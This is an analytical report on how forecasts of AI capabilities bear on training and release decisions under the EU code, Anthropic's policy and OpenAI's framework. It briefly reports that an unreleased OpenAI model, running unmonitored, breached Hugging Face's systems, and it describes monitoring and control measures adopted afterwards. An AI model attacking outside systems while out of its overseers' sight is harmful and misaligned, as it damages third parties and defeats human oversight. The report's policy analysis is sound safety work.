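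Language models have been tested more on ordinary forecasting questions with known answers. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gave models relevant news articles and told them to act as superforecasters. The models appeared to outperform the human crowd but still scored worse than the best human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes AI forecasters in 2026 as nearly as accurate as top humans and improving quickly.

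Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that superforecasters still lead on ForecastBench. Good Judgment has an interest in this conclusion because it sells superforecasters' predictions. It also warns that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, and that most of those had the shortest time horizons. This limits the evidence for both sides. Accurate predictions of next month's events don't show that a model can predict when AI will let a novice assemble a virus.

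## What the record implies for decisions on training and release

Forecasting errors affect safety only if someone acts on the forecasts, for example when a developer or regulator uses them to help decide whether a model may be trained, used internally or released. The European Union's code for AI developers requires forecasts for such decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic rely mainly on tests of models they have already built, though their decisions also depend on what they expect to happen next.

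### The duty to forecast in the EU code

Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models can show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Its safety chapter requires each signatory to divide a risk into tiers defined by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The signatory must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

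Signatories can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must include its assumptions and uncertainties. They may use surveys, combined forecasts and estimates made with other companies. They must try to gather relevant evidence from models already on the market. The estimates go into a document that the EU's AI Office receives unredacted. In July 2026 the office discussed with signatories how information on real-world use could support monitoring and risk assessment, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

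Surveys such as LEAP usually cover the best model from any developer, while this duty covers only the company's own models. The company knows its training plans and unreleased test results, so it may forecast better than outsiders. It also has a reason to prefer later dates, because an early date would lead people to question whether its safeguards will be ready. No company appears to have published its past estimates alongside the outcomes, so the errors of outside forecasters are only a rough guide to the accuracy of company estimates.

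Under a separate rule, signatories may develop, release or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that they soon won't be, the signatory must take measures such as restricting the release or adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again.

This rule allows a forecast to trigger action before a model reaches the next tier, but it does not specify how many months count as "soon" or how likely the crossing has to be. A company that reports a 10% chance of reaching the next tier within a year has met its duty to forecast, but whether it must also act is open to interpretation.

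The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also requires companies to apply a safety margin when judging whether a risk is acceptable, and one factor in setting that margin is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company that had repeatedly underestimated its models would therefore need a larger margin, so past forecasting errors could directly affect its release decisions. However, the clause on safety margins refers to risk assessments in general, and neither it nor the clause on timelines requires companies to check how accurate their earlier predicted dates were.

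In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices align with the code and with California's law on advanced AI.

### Where expectations enter Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, commits the company to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It does not require the company to estimate when its models will reach a capability threshold, though expectations about the future still matter in two parts of the policy.

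Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated AI research as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It will also do so if it sees AI capabilities improving at least twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, or expects them to, provided that automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration seems likely. Under this second condition, Anthropic can treat the threshold as crossed because it expects the speedup, even if it hasn't yet observed it.

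Measurement may not be precise enough to show whether the pace has doubled. METR's October 2026 estimate for Anthropic has a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, which is consistent with either answer. Anthropic acknowledges that the doubling threshold has been difficult to define in practice.

The other place is an appendix about competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model above this threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delaying development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic separately commits that if all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match those measures, delaying its own work if necessary.

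A forecast of faster progress can therefore weaken a safety commitment. If Anthropic expects a rival to catch up within months, it no longer has clear evidence of a lead, and the first commitment does not apply. Uncertainty about rivals has the same effect. Assuming that every developer will move faster, as a cautious response to past underestimates, would make this commitment less likely to apply.

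Anthropic's earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research nonprofit GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place commitments it won't follow. It adds that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic applies the new policy and how other companies respond.

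Anthropic also tried to use a safety margin in place of a predicted date. Its first policy, in 2023, called for a sixfold margin in the scale of training between current models and the next threshold. Anthropic dropped this figure in 2024. It later explained that its techniques could not give confident predictions about the margin, but that "quantitative predictions may become necessary" (Anthropic, 2026, policy history page).

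The margin would have depended on a forecast anyway. In an example in the current policy, developers use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase in effective scale. At that rate, a sixfold margin lasts

ln 6 / ln 9 ≈ 0.82 years

or about ten months. If progress doubled, as in the policy's definition of dramatic acceleration, the yearly increase would be 81-fold and the same margin would last about five months. A company that needed eight months to prepare its safeguards would be ready in time in the first case and three months late in the second.

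### The argument against relying on forecasts

The case against using human forecasts to plan safeguards has four premises:

1. Safeguards take time to prepare.
2. Forecasts determine when preparation starts.
3. Forecasts have put several thresholds years too late.
4. Late preparation is costly.

If all four are true, relying on the forecasts will sometimes leave people unprotected when they could have been safe.

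How long preparation takes depends on the safeguard. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans for safeguards, some still in development, that included filters on questions and answers, vetting of trusted users and controls on hardware purchases. In April 2026 it reported that it had launched its "moonshot" research projects, which its policy describes as a search for unprecedented protection against the best-resourced attackers. Work like this has to start before a test shows that a model is dangerous. By contrast, a company can restrict access to a model or stop a training run almost immediately. The case for acting before a test shows danger is therefore much stronger for computer security and new laws than for limits on release.

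The second premise is the weakest if it refers to published surveys, because neither the EU code nor Anthropic's policy ties the start of preparation to a survey's median date. But companies can't avoid forecasting altogether. A company that starts a two-year security project before any model needs it must expect that one will. Managers who ignore formal forecasts will rely on their own expectations, which perhaps nobody has written down or scored.

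Forecasters underestimated models in the first MATH forecasts and the virology test forecasts. This is good evidence for the third premise, though both sets of forecasts were about what a model could do by itself. Forecasters overestimated the results of the laboratory trial and SWE-bench Verified.

Applying the same correction to every forecast would often make the forecasts worse, even though some predicted progress too late. Suppose a planner assumes faster progress than forecasters predict by doubling the odds of success in each median forecast. A forecast of 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, would become 75%, or odds of 3 to 1.

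| Question | Median forecast | After correction | Result | Effect of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 62% | 76.5% | 82% | Closer |
| OSWorld | 60% | 75% | 72.6% | Closer |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 93.6% | 80.9% | Further away |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 57.1% | 40.7% | Further away |
| Novices with AI completing the laboratory tasks | 27% | 42.5% | 5.2% | Further away |

The correction improves two forecasts but makes three worse, and the largest error grows from about 22 points to 37. A planner would do better to correct forecasts of test scores and of uplift separately, though support for this is also limited because the evidence on uplift in the laboratory comes from one trial with models from 2025.

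The argument that preparing too early does much less harm than preparing too late is a reasonable defense of the uniform correction when safeguards are cheap and don't inconvenience anyone. It is less convincing when the safeguard is a filter that also stops legitimate virologists from getting help, or when the company would withhold a useful model.

The consequences of late preparation depend on who controls the model. A developer whose safeguards are unfinished can postpone the release, losing mainly time and revenue, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Postponing a release also does not prevent harm during testing, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when an unreleased model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Governments have a harder problem because they may have no power to delay a model built in another country.

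Participants in LEAP's survey of May and June 2026 also thought faster AI progress would be more dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that both optimists and pessimists reasoned that fast progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. The median expert's estimates, which are opinions rather than measurements, were a 0.08% chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is slow, and 1% if it is rapid. The institute summarises the effect of rapid progress as roughly a fivefold increase in risk, which fits the forecasts for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

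The four premises give a good reason not to use a survey's median date to schedule safeguards that take a long time to put in place. They do not show that planners would do better without forecasts.

### A worked decision

Suppose that preparing a safeguard costs 1 unit, and that being unprepared when a model crosses the threshold costs 20. If p is the chance of a crossing and the safeguard works perfectly, preparation pays when

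20p > 1, or p > 5%

A forecaster who puts the chance at 3% will advise against preparing. If the true chance is 10%, the expected loss from being unprepared is 0.10 × 20 = 2. A planner who follows the advice saves the 1 unit that preparing would have taken, so the forecaster's mistake leads to a net loss of 1 unit on average.

Other errors of the same size, or larger ones, can matter less:

| Forecast | True chance | Decision | Expected cost of the error | Expected increase in Brier score |
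|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | Do not prepare | 1 | 0.0049 |
| 10% | 3% | Prepare | 0.4 | 0.0049 |
| 30% | 10% | Prepare | 0 | 0.04 |

The last column is the squared difference between the forecast and the true chance, which is how much the error adds to the forecaster's Brier score on average. By this measure, the forecast of 30% is about eight times as bad as the forecast of 3%. But for this decision a forecast only has to be on the correct side of 5%, so the forecast of 30% does no harm, because the planner should prepare at either 10% or 30%. The forecaster with the best score is therefore not always the most useful one.

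Safeguards seldom work perfectly. If this one prevented half of the loss, preparation would be worthwhile only if the chance of a crossing exceeded 10%. If it prevented nine-tenths, the chance would have to exceed about 5.6%. Experts in the 2025 biorisk survey expected two safeguards together to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but that figure is itself a forecast.

Preparation takes time, so a planner needs the probability of an early crossing as well as the median date. Suppose a safeguard takes two years to build, so a planner who waits a year to start will have it in three. Starting now helps if a model crosses the threshold within those three years. Suppose also that lacking the safeguard in the third year, when a model has already crossed, would be 20 times as bad as starting a year earlier.

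One forecaster expects the crossing in five years, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of one year. This forecaster gives about a 2.3% chance that it happens within three years, so the planner should wait. Another forecaster has a median of ten years but thinks the threshold, while uncrossed, has the same chance of being crossed in every year. The chance within three years is then

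1 − 0.5^(3/10) ≈ 19%

and the planner should start now. The forecast with the later median gives the stronger reason to begin.

If the yearly chance is constant, a forecast for the virology test with a median six years away implies a chance of about 11% each year. By the same reasoning, that would have justified preparing at once at the costs in this example, even though the median turned out to be years too late. With a median fifteen years away, the yearly chance would have been just below the break-even point.

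Forecasts of low probabilities are the hardest to check. Researchers would need about 80 independent questions to have an 80% chance of clearly distinguishing a forecaster whose 3% events happen 3% of the time from one whose 3% events happen 10% of the time. No survey of dangerous AI capabilities has come close to that number. A planner who considers preparation worthwhile above a 5% chance therefore has little evidence for trusting a forecast of 3%, and may reasonably prepare anyway if doing so takes few resources.

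### Forecasts as triggers, schedules and evidence

A forecast could be the only trigger for stopping training or release, used whenever the predicted risk passes a set level. This approach is most defensible for decisions that developers and governments must make before there is a model to test, such as whether to start a very large training run or pass a law that will take two years to come into force. The EU code's rule on reasonably foreseeable risks comes closest to this approach, but it applies alongside tests, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI advocates relying on a forecast alone.

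There are good reasons not to let a forecast automatically stop a company's work. Low probabilities are difficult to check, and forecasters would have a strong motive to influence the decision. Employees might predict later dates to keep a project going, and outside experts who favour caution might predict earlier ones. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty, but a prize of a few hundred dollars is small compared with the value of a training run.

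Using forecasts to schedule tests and preparation is easier to defend, and the EU code supports this use because it calls for timelines and a description of the safeguards each tier will need. Mistakes also do less harm. If the forecast date is too early, the company runs a test too soon or finishes a safeguard before needing it. If the date is too late, a test may still detect the capability before release, provided the company tests often enough.

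Developers can schedule tests by how much their models have progressed, without predicting a date. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the company repeated its full assessment after a fourfold increase in the effective scale of training or after six months of other accumulated improvements. At the ninefold yearly growth in its later example, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If progress were twice as fast, it would take less than four, and the test would move up accordingly, whereas one scheduled for next spring would come too late. This approach works only for tests, because a security project that takes two years still has to start from a forecast of when it will be needed.

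Forecasts can also be used alongside measurements. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists forecasts of general trends, expert interviews and expert panels among the methods for gathering information about a risk, and it requires that information to help shape the tests. Anthropic's "observe or expect" wording combines forecasts and measurements differently.

The best argument for combining tests with forecasts is that test results also need interpretation, as the virology scores and METR's longest time horizons did. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Independent forecasters could at least provide a second opinion that can later be scored for accuracy.

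A committee with many inputs and no rule for combining them can justify almost any decision. If a low forecast supports a release but a high one never prevents it, the forecast does not affect the decision. A company could avoid this by writing down beforehand how its decision would differ if the forecast were 3%, 10% or 30%.

### OpenAI's decision to hold back work on Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI acted on uncertainty about Astra, a model it had built but not yet released. It announced that, based on preliminary results, it could not "rule out" that Astra reached the Critical level for cyber security. OpenAI defines this level in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for abilities that create new risks of severe harm. A model reaches it if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry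 out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On 18 August, it cited the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face breach as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The company paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and put its largest planned run on hold (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It also began rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

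OpenAI had a model and some test results, and had to decide how much doubt about whether the model had reached the Critical level should be enough to justify stricter controls. This did not require predicting when AI would reach that level. By the reasoning of the worked example, if being unprepared was twenty times as bad as applying the controls, a chance above 5% that Astra had reached the level was enough.

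However, "cannot rule out" is too vague to be a general rule. Read literally, it applies whether the probability is 0.1% or 40%, so a company could use it to stop almost any project or ignore it when stopping was inconvenient. OpenAI's later decision to rate Astra Critical makes the earlier caution look justified. But this is only one case, and OpenAI made both judgements itself.

OpenAI added controls because it could not rule out a danger. Uncertainty has the opposite effect on Anthropic's commitment to delay, which applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence of a lead over competitors. When forecasts are poor, what a developer does when in doubt may matter more than the forecast.

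The Hugging Face breach shows the limits of waiting for test results. Another unreleased model, not Astra, carried out the attack, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring that model. An earlier forecast of such behaviour might have led OpenAI to install monitoring in time, though it could have monitored all its strongest models as a standing precaution without one.

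OpenAI has since moved towards precautions that apply whether or not anyone expects a particular model to be dangerous. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes training its leading models without live internet access, monitoring all internal uses that involve tools, and requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release. The company bears the burden of these rules even when a model turns out to be harmless.

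The cost can be substantial. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed, and that the company now requires it for its most capable training runs. For a hypothetical run that costs $1 billion, this would be about $200 million. If the monitoring reliably prevented a $10 billion accident, about as damaging as NotPetya, it would pay for itself when the chance of such an accident exceeded

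0.2 / 10 = 2%

But if OpenAI itself would bear only $1 billion of the damage, the monitoring would be worth its cost to the company only at probabilities above 20%. Between 2% and 20%, the company and the public would disagree about whether to monitor even if they accepted the same forecast, which is one argument for letting governments set the rule.

### Forecasts of government restrictions

In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

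For a company that plans to release models in the next two years, the experts' 25% chance of a restriction by 2028 is more relevant than their 2030 date. If each date means the end of the year, and the chance is constant within each period, their figures imply that the yearly chance rises from about 11% until the end of 2028 to 18% in 2029 and 2030, then falls slightly to 16% from 2031 through 2034.

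Participants who expected an early government restriction saw Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived, and pointed to EU enforcement powers that would take effect in August 2026. Those who expected it later argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may publish it. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was also voluntary, and it cannot resolve the question because no government ordered it.

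On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count either, because the question was about a first release and Anthropic had already released both models. A participant who expected the government to intervene soon would have been largely right about its willingness to act but received no credit. The directive is still a good reason to expect a qualifying restriction somewhat sooner than the survey's medians, although a government that limits foreign access after a release may not be willing to block a release at home.
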